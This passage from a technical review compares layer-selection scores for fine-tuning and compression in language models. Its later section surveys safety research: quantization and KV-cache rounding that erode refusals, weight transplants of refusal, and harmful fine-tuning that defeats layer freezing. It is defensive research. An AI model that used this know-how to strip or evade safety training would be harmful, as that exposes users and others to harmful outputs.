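The factor A_l differs between layers, so a lower similarity guarantees a higher bound only among layers with the same A_l. A_l also includes how strongly the task depends on the direction in which the layer moves the residual stream. This dependence is a large part of what an engineer would want to learn from the score, but the theorem takes it as given.

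The Fisher choice failed badly in DeBERTa while the CKA choice worked, which is odd if similarity and Fisher information select nearly the same layers. The results don't strictly conflict, because the models and similarity measures differ, but they suggest that Fisher information doesn't explain every case where similarity works. This fits the theoretical argument that a high Fisher score makes fast learning possible but doesn't guarantee it.

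### Removal damage as a guide to training

In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) choose layers by a form of removal damage. Before fine-tuning, they set a layer's attention output to zero and record how much the probability of the model's preferred next token changes. They do the same for the layer's feed-forward output and add the two changes. The default version needs 30 prompts from the new task and takes about a minute or less.

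They compared the ranking with three alternatives by training a 36-layer model on Chinese instructions at several layer budgets. The table shows some of the resulting perplexities (lower is better).

| Layers trained | Highest removal damage | Random | First layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.1 | 24.6 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| 12 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
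| 28 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 36 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Choosing layers by removal damage clearly beat choosing them at random when only a few layers were trained. Training 12 layers chosen this way worked about as well as training 15 to 16 random layers (16 random layers reached 11.9). Training the first layers instead worked equally well at four layers and better at 28. In a smaller model, Zuo and colleagues found that layers 0 to 2 ranked among the top seven for all four datasets they tried, so the top four layers by removal damage may be almost the same as the first four.

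This experiment also shows that training a few layers is not always enough. Perplexity more than halved when the number of trained layers rose from 12 to 36. Yet in the paper's main experiment, on commonsense questions, training eight of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 layers gave 59.1% accuracy, while training all of them gave 56.9%. Predicting new text well seems to require changes throughout the network, while answering multiple-choice questions may require little more than learning the right format and somewhat redirecting what the model already knows.

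The advantage over training all layers shrank in larger models. Training about 30% of the layers raised scores by 1.2 to 2.2 points in four models of up to 3 billion parameters, made no difference in Qwen3-8B and lowered the score by 0.2 points in Qwen3-32B. Runs with other random seeds gave average gains of 0.2 to 0.5 points in the two larger models. Some differences between the paper's absolute scores are also hard to explain. Apparently the same 3-billion-parameter model, with all layers trained and the same LoRA rank and amount of training data, averages 66.9% in one table and 58.1% in another.

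Zuo and colleagues conclude that the important layers depend on the task. On average, the top seven layers for a pair of datasets had 39.5% of their combined layers in common. The least similar pairs shared only three layers, which must be layers 0 to 2, while the top seven for English and Chinese instructions had six in common. Some of the difference between tasks is noise, though. When the researchers recomputed the ranking in other models for the same task with a new sample of 30 prompts, the overlap was between 65% and 75%.

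The paper also compares removal damage before training with each layer's contribution after training, and finds rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.89 across five LoRA configurations. These correlations do not directly show that the score predicts where LoRA acts, because a layer that matters to the original model will usually matter to the trained one even if its LoRA matrices do nothing. A similar measurement in the paper suggests that this happens. The paper attributes 58.4% of LoRA's effect to feed-forward networks, but a model with no LoRA at all gave shares of 56% to 60%. The comparison with random layers is therefore better evidence for the method than these correlations.

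### One score for pruning and for training

Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LAYERIF*, use a single score for both compression and fine-tuning, which is exactly what the engineer hopes to do. The score estimates how much each training example affects the loss on validation examples through one layer alone:

I_l(z) = Σ_j g_l(v_j)′ H_l⁻¹ g_l(z)

Here g_l(z) is the gradient for layer l's weights on training example z, the v_j are validation examples, and H_l is that layer's Hessian. The layer's score is the sum of the positive values over all training examples. Askari and colleagues interpret a large score as a sign that the layer is undertrained for the task.

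Each layer's score sets what share of its weights to delete in pruning and how many LoRA modules, or "experts", it gets in fine-tuning. A small router chooses which experts to apply to each token.

In the paper's formulas, the share of weights pruned and the number of experts both grow with the size of the score, so the layers that lose the most weights get the most experts. CKA and cosine selection do the opposite and train the layers that pruning would keep. Both rules are plausible, since undertrained layers have more room to improve and less learning to damage, while the layers that pruning would keep have more influence over the output. The paper is inconsistent about which layers to prune more. Its introduction says those with low influence, but its method section says those that are poorly trained and treats low influence as a sign of good training.

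With 160 experts spread over Mistral-7B's 32 layers, the best of three versions of the score averaged 82.3% on five tests. Giving every layer five experts scored 80.5%, as did AlphaLoRA, an earlier method that allocates experts using the same spectral theory as AlphaPruning. A fixed rule that gave eight experts to each of the early layers and fewer to later ones scored 81.0%, while the reverse pattern scored 74.8%. In this comparison, a spectral score useful for pruning was no better than an even split for deciding where to add trainable parameters.

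Askari and colleagues' allocation beat AlphaLoRA by an average of three points across three numbers of experts (p = 0.03). In Gemma-7B, it beat AlphaLoRA by 1.3 points but another fixed rule by only 0.3. With half of Mistral's weights deleted, accuracy averaged 58.8% under their allocation and 58.5% under equal pruning, while AlphaPruning did slightly worse than equal pruning. Neither the fine-tuning nor the pruning experiments included random allocations.

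The score also depends heavily on how it is computed. Askari and colleagues recalculated the expert allocations with an estimate of influence that leaves out the Hessian and takes less compute. Across the five datasets, the rank correlation between the original and recalculated allocations ranged from −0.69 to 0.44 and averaged about −0.05. They conclude that the simpler estimate fails to capture layer quality. But this comparison covers only the allocations, not the accuracy of models trained with them, so the recalculated allocations might have worked just as well, in which case the exact allocation would hardly matter.

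### A ranking that lost to random choice

The clearest negative result comes from *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026), a method for speeding up LoRA training on a model whose frozen weights are stored in 4 bits. Islam first planned to choose where to put LoRA matrices by weight density, a score based on the share of weights close to zero that needs no data and takes seconds to compute. Islam tested this on phi-1.5, which has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and ranked its 144 weight matrices individually rather than ranking whole layers. The reported accuracies are averages over eight commonsense tests.

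| Matrices chosen by | 50% trained, run A | 50% trained, run B | 70% trained, run A | 70% trained, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight density | 73.6% | 72.4% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| Weight size | 74.2% | 73.0% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Random | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 74.2% |

Density came last in all four comparisons. Repeated runs of one configuration typically varied by about 0.25 points, so the gaps of around one point at the 50% budget are unlikely to be noise, but the gaps at 70% might be noise. Weight size, a standard pruning criterion, also failed to beat random choice, but this is not independent evidence because 68 of the 72 matrices it selected at the smaller budget were also selected by density.

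Density tended to select matrices higher in the network, so Islam tested whether depth caused the gap by drawing new random sets with the same distribution over depth. These recovered about three quarters of the gap, so depth could explain about a quarter. The type of matrix is a more likely cause. At the 50% budget, density selected all 24 query matrices, which help determine which tokens receive attention, but only one of the 24 value matrices, which determine what information attention moves. Zuo and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. When they switched off LoRA in one type of attention matrix at a time, value matrices accounted for 46% of the effect and query matrices for about 27%.

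This kind of failure cannot affect a method that selects whole layers and trains the same matrices in each, as the CKA and cosine methods do, so the result is weak evidence against Block Influence. It is stronger evidence against using any weight-only score without testing it, because a score that compares matrices of different types may mostly sort them by type.

Islam also tested a quantization score, although not for choosing where to train. The method keeps a fifth of the matrices in 16 bits, originally those with the largest rounding error. Islam compared this set with ten random sets in each of 15 settings, covering five models and three budgets. The set with the largest errors had a lower perplexity than the typical random set in 11 of the 15 settings, but the median difference was only 0.01. After fine-tuning, phi-1.5 scored 74.9% with the largest-error matrices kept in 16 bits, 74.6%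 with random ones and 74.9% with the smallest-error ones.

One possible reason for the null result is that rounding error alone does not measure quantization sensitivity. Islam suggests another reason, that LoRA training can compensate for small errors wherever they occur. If so, differences between layers that matter in a compressed model may disappear after fine-tuning.

The experiment also shows that a random baseline can easily mislead. Islam first gave the random sets the same number of matrices as the sets chosen by error. The matrices with the largest errors tended to be small, so the random sets contained more 16-bit weights, and in Llama-3.2-1B they performed better for that reason alone. Matching the total number of weights removed this advantage.

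### Bottom, middle or top?

Experiments that choose layers by position help show what a score would have to predict. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained only the bottom or top layers of Llama-3.1-8B to write responses that people prefer, which is closer to changing behaviour than teaching mathematics is. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. They then measured how often an automated judge preferred the model's answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

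| Layers trained | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 3.6% |
| Top layer | 8.2% |
| Top three | 10.4% |
| Bottom layer | 24.8% |
| Bottom three | 25.3% |
| All | 26.2% |

Training the bottom layer alone achieved 94% of the gain from training the whole model. On AlpacaEval 2, another comparison of responses, it achieved about 70% of the length-corrected gain. A change at the bottom passes through every later layer, unlike a change at the top, which can only adjust the output directly.

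*Beyond Activation Alignment* found that the last layer of the closely related LLaMA-3-8B was by far the most sensitive to quantization. Using that ranking to choose a single layer for preference training would lead to one of the worst choices. However, Zhu and colleagues did not try any middle layers, and they used the same learning rate for all four choices. Their other experiments show that training settings can change the results a lot, so the top layers might have done better with settings tuned for them.

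Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, seems to work best on the middle layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained only the layers between 20% and 80% of the network's depth. This gave 37.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 28% for LoRA in all layers. They report the same tendency in OLMo2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and in Mistral-7B. Training only the bottom fifth or only the top fifth did worse, but those blocks contain a third as many layers as the middle block, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from that of the number of layers trained.

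Weight change during full fine-tuning was a poor guide to which layers to train. Zhao and colleagues compared published models before and after supervised fine-tuning and found the largest weight changes in the top layers, which they also found to be a poor choice for training. Hidden states changed most there too. In OLMo2-32B, the CKA similarity between hidden states before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end.

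Part of the reason may be the way gradients travel through the network. Using the slope matrices J from the theory section, the gradient that reaches the stream after layer l is

g_l = (I + J_(l+1))′ … (I + J_L)′ g_L

where g_L is the gradient at the end of the network. The size of a layer's gradient therefore depends on all the layers above it, as well as on how useful that layer is for the task. The optimizer changes the picture again. Adam and its variants divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If one layer's gradients are steadily around 0.001 and another's around 0.1, both layers move by about the same amount per step. Their weights end up at different distances from the start mainly if the gradients in one layer keep pointing the same way while those in the other fluctuate. A profile of weight changes can thus be flat when layers differ in importance,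 or steep when they do not.

The profile also depends on which layers are trained. Zuo and colleagues found that gradients in their selected layers were 1.4 to 1.8 times larger when they trained only those layers than when they trained all of them. This fits the idea that layers can partly substitute for one another, so that training fewer layers concentrates changes that would otherwise be spread across more of them.

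These experiments do not identify one best region for every kind of training. When Islam put LoRA matrices only in the top 70% of phi-1.5's network, the model scored 3.7 points lower than even with the failed density ranking, so leaving out the bottom layers hurt performance. The expert allocations for Mistral also favoured early layers, but in RoBERTa the first six layers were the worst choice. The choice of layer may matter less in reinforcement learning, since Sinii and colleagues found that steering vectors trained at many layers gave similar accuracy in mathematics.

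The position of the trained layers also affects training time, which complicates comparisons between methods. If all trained layers are near the top, the gradient calculation can stop at the lowest of them. Islam's faster setting trains about 11% faster than standard 4-bit LoRA this way, but loses 0.1 to 1.5 points of accuracy. Methods that choose layers by score lose this speedup if they pick even one very early layer.

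### Did the scores find good layers?

The random baselines separate the benefit of a score from the benefit of training fewer layers. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, models trained on the selected layers kept 9.7 points more general ability on average than models trained on all layers. Models trained on random layers kept 4.9 points more, so about half the benefit did not depend on the score. In mathematics, training random layers worked about as well as training all layers, and training the selected layers gained 0.8 points.

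*Where to Adapt Matters* and Zuo and colleagues provide some evidence that their scores can be used to select better-than-average layers. The results from Ogawa and colleagues and from Askari and colleagues are also compatible with many subsets of layers being nearly as good. Naim and colleagues' experiments suggest the same, since Llama learned new tasks about equally well after losing up to four layers. The scores look weaker when compared with fixed rules, which are a harder test than random choice. Choosing layers by CKA was barely better than choosing the middle half, and choosing them by removal damage was worse than choosing the first layers at large budgets.

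Even if scores help choose which half of the layers to fine-tune, that is weak evidence that they can help choose a single layer. Two random halves of a 32-layer model share eight layers on average, so most selections contain plenty of useful layers. Steering usually needs a single layer, and that choice can make a large difference, as the gap between the bottom and top layers in preference training shows. The studies that chose layers by score also taught mathematics, programming or question answering, and none tried to make a model less sycophantic or more honest. The preference experiment came closest to such a change, but it did not use a score.

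An engineer could test a score on a behaviour of this kind by training only the selected layers in one model and random sets of layers, with the same number of trainable weights, in several others. A useless score would beat ten random sets by chance about one time in 11, and reducing that to one in 20 would take 19 sets. Comparing against the first, middle and last layers as well would show whether the score does more than identify a region of the network.

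## Safety experiments: quantization, weight transplants and frozen layers

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have tried to find the layers responsible for refusal. Some compress one layer at a time and count how many harmful requests the model stops refusing. Others copy weights from a safety-trained model into one without that training, or try to restore refusal after harmful fine-tuning has removed it. If these methods all identified the same layers, an engineer could use a compression ranking to decide which layers to protect. No study in this section compares all of these methods within one model, but a few models appear in more than one study.

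### Refusal can fall while quality holds

A ranking computed on general text can predict a loss of refusal only if refusal and general quality fall together. Kadadekar (2026) tested this in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* on 51 combinations of model and precision, including six baselines. In nine of them, the quality score stayed within two percentage points of the baseline or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine came from the 11 models compressed to four bits with AWQ or GPTQ, two common quantization methods. The largest drop in refusal was 68 points, in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

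The quality score in that comparison measures how closely a reply resembles a reference text, and it rose by 8.5 points in the model that lost the most refusals. Rounding rarely makes a model better, so the score probably reflects something besides quality, such as style or length. The wider pattern does not depend on that score, because Kadadekar paired several quality measures with several safety measures, and the correlation for each of the 36 pairings was positive in some models and negative in others.

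Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Q-resafe*, using a test of conversation quality. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization. After 4-bit quantization with a method that also fine-tunes the model on harmless text, it complied with 16.9%, while its conversation score went from 6.65 to 6.71. When the fine-tuning text was ten harmful examples instead, it complied with 71.2%. The data used during quantization can therefore affect refusal more than the rounding does.

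Rounding could weaken refusal because of the particular errors it makes, or because any errors of that size would. Kaya (2026) tested this in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. Four-bit rounding made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue a harmful reply that the experimenter had started for it (24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%). It made Llama-3.2-3B less likely to comply with adversarial requests (34.8%, down from 45.0%). When Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, the average shift over six random versions was +0.4 percentage points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama. Reversing the sign of the real errors moved both rates in the opposite direction from ordinary rounding, though neither of these reversed shifts was statistically significant by itself.

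Scaling the real rounding errors up or down changed compliance roughly in proportion. This fits the first-order argument from the theory section. Training flattens the average loss on general text but not necessarily refusal, so rounding errors can push refusal up or down. Halving Llama's rounding errors cut the rise in loss from 0.038 to 0.005, but compliance was still 5.8 points lower than in the original model, more than half the drop caused by the full errors. A sensitivity score computed on general text would have missed most of this change and could not have shown whether compliance would rise or fall.

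Kaya perturbed all the layers together, so the experiment does not show which ones caused the shifts. The shifts may also depend on the file format, because another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model. Kadadekar found that Q4_K_M never changed refusal by more than three points.

### Quantizing the attention cache one layer at a time

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights alone and rounded the cache, which holds the key and value vectors that each layer stores for earlier tokens. They stored one layer's cache in three bits and the others in 16, then counted how many of the model's original refusals turned into compliance. The table shows the most sensitive layer in each of four models, with layers numbered from 0.

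| Model | Number of layers | Most sensitive layer | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 3 | 34.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 31 | 23.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 1 | 5.4% |

The most sensitive layer is near the start in three of the models but about two thirds of the way up in Yi, at layer 31, so a rule based on relative depth would fail. The number of sensitive layers also varies, with 12 layers in Mistral and 33 in Yi where rounding that layer alone removed more than 10% of refusals.

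Gemma's 5.4% could be partly noise. In Kaya's test with a reply already started, even an 8-bit copy changed the judged outcome for 3% to 10% of prompts without shifting the overall rate. Xu and colleagues count only refusals that become compliance, so random changes would always look like damage. This noise is probably smaller with ordinary prompts, since Qwen lost only 0.2% of its refusals with an 8-bit cache.

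Qwen's layer 0 may matter for all of the model's output, not just refusals. Storing Qwen's whole cache in six bits multiplied its perplexity by 1,803. In other models, perplexity and refusal did not change in proportion. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 lost 1.7% of its refusals although its perplexity reached 31. These figures come from rounding every layer's cache, so they do not show whether perplexity would have identified the same layers.

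A layer's sensitivity also depends on how the quantizer spaces its grid. In the layer scan, all coordinates of a layer's keys or values share one grid, so outliers make it coarse, as they do for weights. Suppose refusal depends on a set S of coordinates whose values span ranges R_c, and the largest range in the layer is R. Xu and colleagues prove that giving each coordinate its own grid removes this share of the squared error in S:

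1 − (average of R_c² over S) / R²

If the largest coordinate spans a range of 10, separate grids remove 99% of the error when the refusal coordinates span 1, but only about 10% when they span 9.5. At Mistral's most sensitive layer, separate grids preserved 77% of the refusals lost with a shared grid. Much of that layer's sensitivity therefore came from sharing a grid with larger values, which has no obvious connection to where steering or freezing would work.

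The scan does help with the problem it was designed for. Xu and colleagues use it, together with the test of separate grids, to decide whether to keep the most sensitive layers in 16 bits, use finer grids or do both. These fixes recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals, although protecting single layers is not enough when damage is spread as widely as in Yi. But the scan and the fixes concern the same rounding errors, so this result is little evidence about whether protecting the same layers from fine-tuning would work.

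Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, choose individual weights to keep in 16 bits instead of whole layers. Their safety score for a weight is

score = (average squared gradient on safety examples) − β × (average squared gradient on general examples)

where β sets how much general importance counts against a weight. This is the Fisher score from pruning, computed on the behaviour of interest and corrected for weights that matter everywhere. Summing it over a layer would give a compression score specific to safety, which would be a better candidate for predicting where to intervene than any score computed on general text.

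Such a score might still fail to predict which models lose their refusals. Kadadekar identified neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts and found that they had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this was true of quantized models in general, whether they lost their refusals or kept them.

### Transplanting refusal into another model

A weight transplant copies selected weights from a safety-trained model into a model that has the same architecture but lacks that training. If the recipient starts refusing, the copied weights carry at least part of the behaviour. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested this on two pairs of models, one built on a 28-layer Qwen model and one on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. The tests used only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the recipient answered, so the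 recipient started from zero refusals.

Copying all the feed-forward networks in the Qwen pair produced 61 refusals on 100 prompts, compared with 8 for copying all the attention weights. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the feed-forward networks. However, these networks hold about seven times as many weights as attention in this model, so the two transplants produced similar numbers of refusals per copied weight. The feed-forward transplant also made the recipient refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

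Zong and colleagues then copied the feed-forward networks in blocks of four layers, adding the most useful block first. They ran this search for each pair on three sets of 30 prompts, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. The consistency is striking, but the margins are small:

- On the larger set of 100 prompts, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals in the Qwen pair and layers 20 to 23 produced 11.
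- In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals on the three sets.
- On one of the sets, five of the seven blocks in the Qwen pair tied at three refusals, and no block in the Llama pair produced any. The number of other safe replies broke these ties.

The best half of the network to transplant differs between the two model pairs, even though the best block covers the same layers in both. Copying both attention and feed-forward weights from the second half of the Qwen pair produced 44 refusals on 100 prompts, compared with 24 from the first half, even though the best block, layers 8 to 11, is in the first half. In the Llama pair, the first half produced 30 refusals on 90 prompts and the second half only 2.

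The effect of transplanting several blocks together is not the sum of their separate effects. On one set of 30 prompts, the eight blocks in the Llama pair produced three refusals in total when transplanted separately and 21 when transplanted together. The seven blocks in the Qwen pair produced a total of 25 refusals separately and 19 together on the same prompts, and the recipient refused 24 times before it received the last block. A score for single layers could not have predicted either result. The Llama result resembles the behavior of the backup components described in the theory section, whose importance also appears only when several parts change at once.

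### Where a weight edit takes effect

An edit can have its largest effect in layers other than those with the highest-scoring weights. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, using a score adapted from pruning. They target obedience to an order to lie, which is related to refusal but not the same.

They start from the Wanda score and replace the activity in it with a contrast between prompts that ask for a false answer and matched prompts that ask for the truth:

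s = |w| × (v·n_false − (1 − v)·n_true)

Here n_false and n_true are the average activity of the weight's input under the two kinds of prompt. With v = 0.27, the score is positive only if the input is more than 2.7 times as active when the model is asked for a falsehood. The method selects the top 4% of weights in each matrix, then shrinks them, deletes them or reverses their sign. When Llama-3.1-8B was told to lie, this raised its share of honest answers from 31.0% to 87.7%.

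Contrasting activity under different kinds of prompt is essential. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues scored weights using activity under only one kind of prompt, as ordinary pruning would, the edit at least doubled the model's perplexity because the score selected large weights that the model needs for many purposes. This is some of the clearest evidence that a pruning score must include information about the behaviour before it can guide an edit. Even with the contrast, the edited Llama's compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as lines for a character in a story, fell by 29 percentage points.

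To find where the edit acts, they kept the same selected weights but edited them in only some layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, editing the first 13 to 16 layers gave 95% of the full gain. Starting from the last layer and working backward, they had to edit at least 19 layers to reach 95%. Editing layer 13 alone gave 46% of the gain in Llama.

In Llama and Phi, the weights with positive scores clustered around the layers where editing had the largest effect. In Falcon, OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B, these weights were spread through the network or more common in later layers, but the gain came mostly from earlier layers. Choosing the layers with the most high-scoring weights would therefore have worked well in two of the five models.

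Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that whether a model complies is determined while it processes the instruction. An edit before that point changes what later layers receive, while an edit after it has to reverse the outcome. Late edits can also reduce the gain. In Phi, editing only the first 26 of 32 layers gave 123% of the gain from editing all of them. They note that a similar method for making models more creative worked mainly through the later layers, so the pattern may not hold for other behaviours.

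### Restoring refusal after harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether finding the layers behind refusal helps to defend it against such fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six models with LoRA on up to 100 harmful examples. With 100 examples, the share of harmful requests that the models explicitly refused fell from above 90% to between 0% and 6%.

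Lee and colleagues then ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's hidden state with the original's, for the prompt and every token of the reply. The layers above kept their damaged weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the state at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, while replacing it at layer 15 restored 77% to 91%. They define the transition depth as the first measured layer where the replacement restores at least half of the possible refusals. This depth is approximate because they usually tested only every third layer in the 32-layer models.

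The state at layer 15 contains everything that layers 0 to 15 of the original model computed, so the result shows that damage above layer 15 cannot stop refusal when the earlier layers are intact. It does not show that layer 15 itself produces refusal. The depth also depends on the attack. In a separate set of runs on Llama, it averaged about layer 12 after training on five harmful examples and layer 17 after training on 100. The depth therefore describes a particular damaged model, not a fixed place where the original model stores refusal.

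Refusal can also be restored without choosing a layer. Lee and colleagues removed the two largest singular directions from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. This returned refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models, but it was less reliable after longer training and failed completely when the attacker had prepared for it.

### Freezing the layers that restore refusal

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of protecting refusal by freezing layers. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the paper located a run of consecutive middle layers that distinguish malicious requests from ordinary ones, then kept those layers fixed while fine-tuning the rest. This largely preserved refusal where full fine-tuning destroyed it, but the training data contained ordinary instructions or hidden triggers, not openly harmful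 examples.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea against an attacker who uses harmful examples and knows which layers are frozen. They froze every layer up to about the transition depth and repeated the attack with 100 examples.

| Model | Number of layers | Transition depth | Frozen layers | Refusal after the attack | New transition depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 0–17 | 0–1% | 27–28 |
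| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 15 | 0–15 | 0–3% | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 15–18 | 0–16 | 0–2% | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 19 | 0–20 | 0–1% | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 31 | 0–31 | 0% | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 36–40 | 0–39 | 0–1% | 43 |

Freezing layers did not preserve explicit refusal in any of the six models. The attack damaged the unfrozen layers, and the transition depth moved above the frozen ones.

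The best evidence that the damage moves comes from Llama. Freezing layers 0 to 5 left the transition depth at 15, freezing layers 0 to 17 moved it to 27 or 28, and freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to about 29 or 30. As Lee and colleagues froze more of the network, the total change to the weights fell to 55% of the unrestricted attack's, but the average change in each trainable matrix rose to 157%. The evidence is weaker in the other models, where they tested only one boundary. In Tulu the depth moved by just two layers, and in some OLMo-2-7B and Yi runs it was already above the frozen layers.

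Freezing the layers that Li and colleagues had published did no better. Lee and colleagues tried this in four models, freezing layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example. Refusal rates after the attack were between 0% and 19%, which was not clearly better in any model than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. An attacker limited to four layers at one end of the network also removed most refusals in nearly every case. Research on knowledge editing similarly found that editing any of many layers can override a fact, wherever the model originally stored it.

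Freezing looked more effective when Lee and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether each reply was harmful, a less strict measure than explicit refusal. In OLMo-2-13B, the attack made 89% to 95% of replies harmful without freezing, but 23% to 63% with layers 0 to 20 frozen. Freezing the same number of layers at the top made almost no difference. Many of the extra harmless replies neither refused nor helped; some, for example, repeated the request and then called it illegal. The benefit was much smaller in Llama, where 89% to 92% of replies were still harmful.

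Freezing layers also preserves refusals when fine-tuning uses only a few harmful examples. After training on five, Llama still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with layers 0 to 17 frozen. It refused 0% to 5% with nothing frozen and 16% to 24% with the same number of top layers frozen. The protection lasted at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. Freezing worked about as well in OLMo-2-7B with 25 examples, and gave partial protection in Tulu and Qwen. In Yi, freezing the top layers worked nearly as well, so that result provides little evidence about which layers matter.

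A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data is more likely to get a few harmful examples mixed in with ordinary ones. When five of 100 training examples were harmful, the frozen Llama's refusal rate stayed between 74% and 92%, and the model still learned most of the intended task. With 15 harmful examples, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%. Finding where refusal recovers can help an engineer choose which layers to freeze against accidental contamination, but freezing them does not stop an attacker who can add more harmful examples.

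### Do the methods agree on depth?

A few models, or close relatives, appear in more than one experiment. The table puts their results together, with layers numbered from 0. The last row comes from the earlier quantization results in *Beyond Activation Alignment*.

| Model | Measurement | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Original hidden states restore refusal after 100 harmful examples | 15 and above |
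| Llama-3.1-8B | One layer's share of the edit against lying is 46% | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Best block of transplanted feed-forward weights | 8–11 |
| Yi-1.5-9B (48 layers) | Original hidden states restore refusal after 100 harmful examples | 36–40 and above |
| Yi-1.5-9B | Rounding the cache loses the most refusals | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 95% of the gain from the edit against lying | The first 13–16 layers |
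| Qwen2.5-7B | Rounding the cache loses the most refusals | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | Published safety layers | 6–12 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rounding the weights raises perplexity the most | 31 |

The three results for Llama-3.1-8B agree only loosely, in that they all point to the first half of the network. A transition depth of 15 marks the point by which the lower layers have done enough, so a strong effect in any layer from 0 to 15, half the network, would seem to agree with it. The transplant result is also weak, since the best block produced at most two refusals in 30, and the edit concerns lying.

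In Yi, the most sensitive cache layer is somewhat below the transition depth. This is weak evidence of a link, because rounding the cache at each of 33 of the 48 layers removed more than a tenth of refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first layer is the most sensitive to cache rounding, while the edit against lying needs about half of the network for its full effect. Cache rounding directly affects only what attention reads, whereas the edit changes both attention and feed-forward weights, so there was little reason to expect the same layers to matter for both.

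The closest comparison between the published safety layers and an ordinary compression score is on Llama-3-8B, where the two disagree. The layer most sensitive to weight quantization is the last one, far from the safety layers. But the safety layers did not protect refusal in Lee and colleagues' test, so they are a doubtful standard for judging the compression score.

Even when two methods point to the same layers, those layers may not be a good place to apply a third. Raj found that steering Llama 2 worked best at layers 11 to 13, which are within the published safety layers for Llama-2-7B-Chat (6 to 14). When Lee and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14 and attacked the model with 100 harmful examples, it refused at most 10% of harmful requests. It refused 5% to 14% when they froze the same number of layers higher up.
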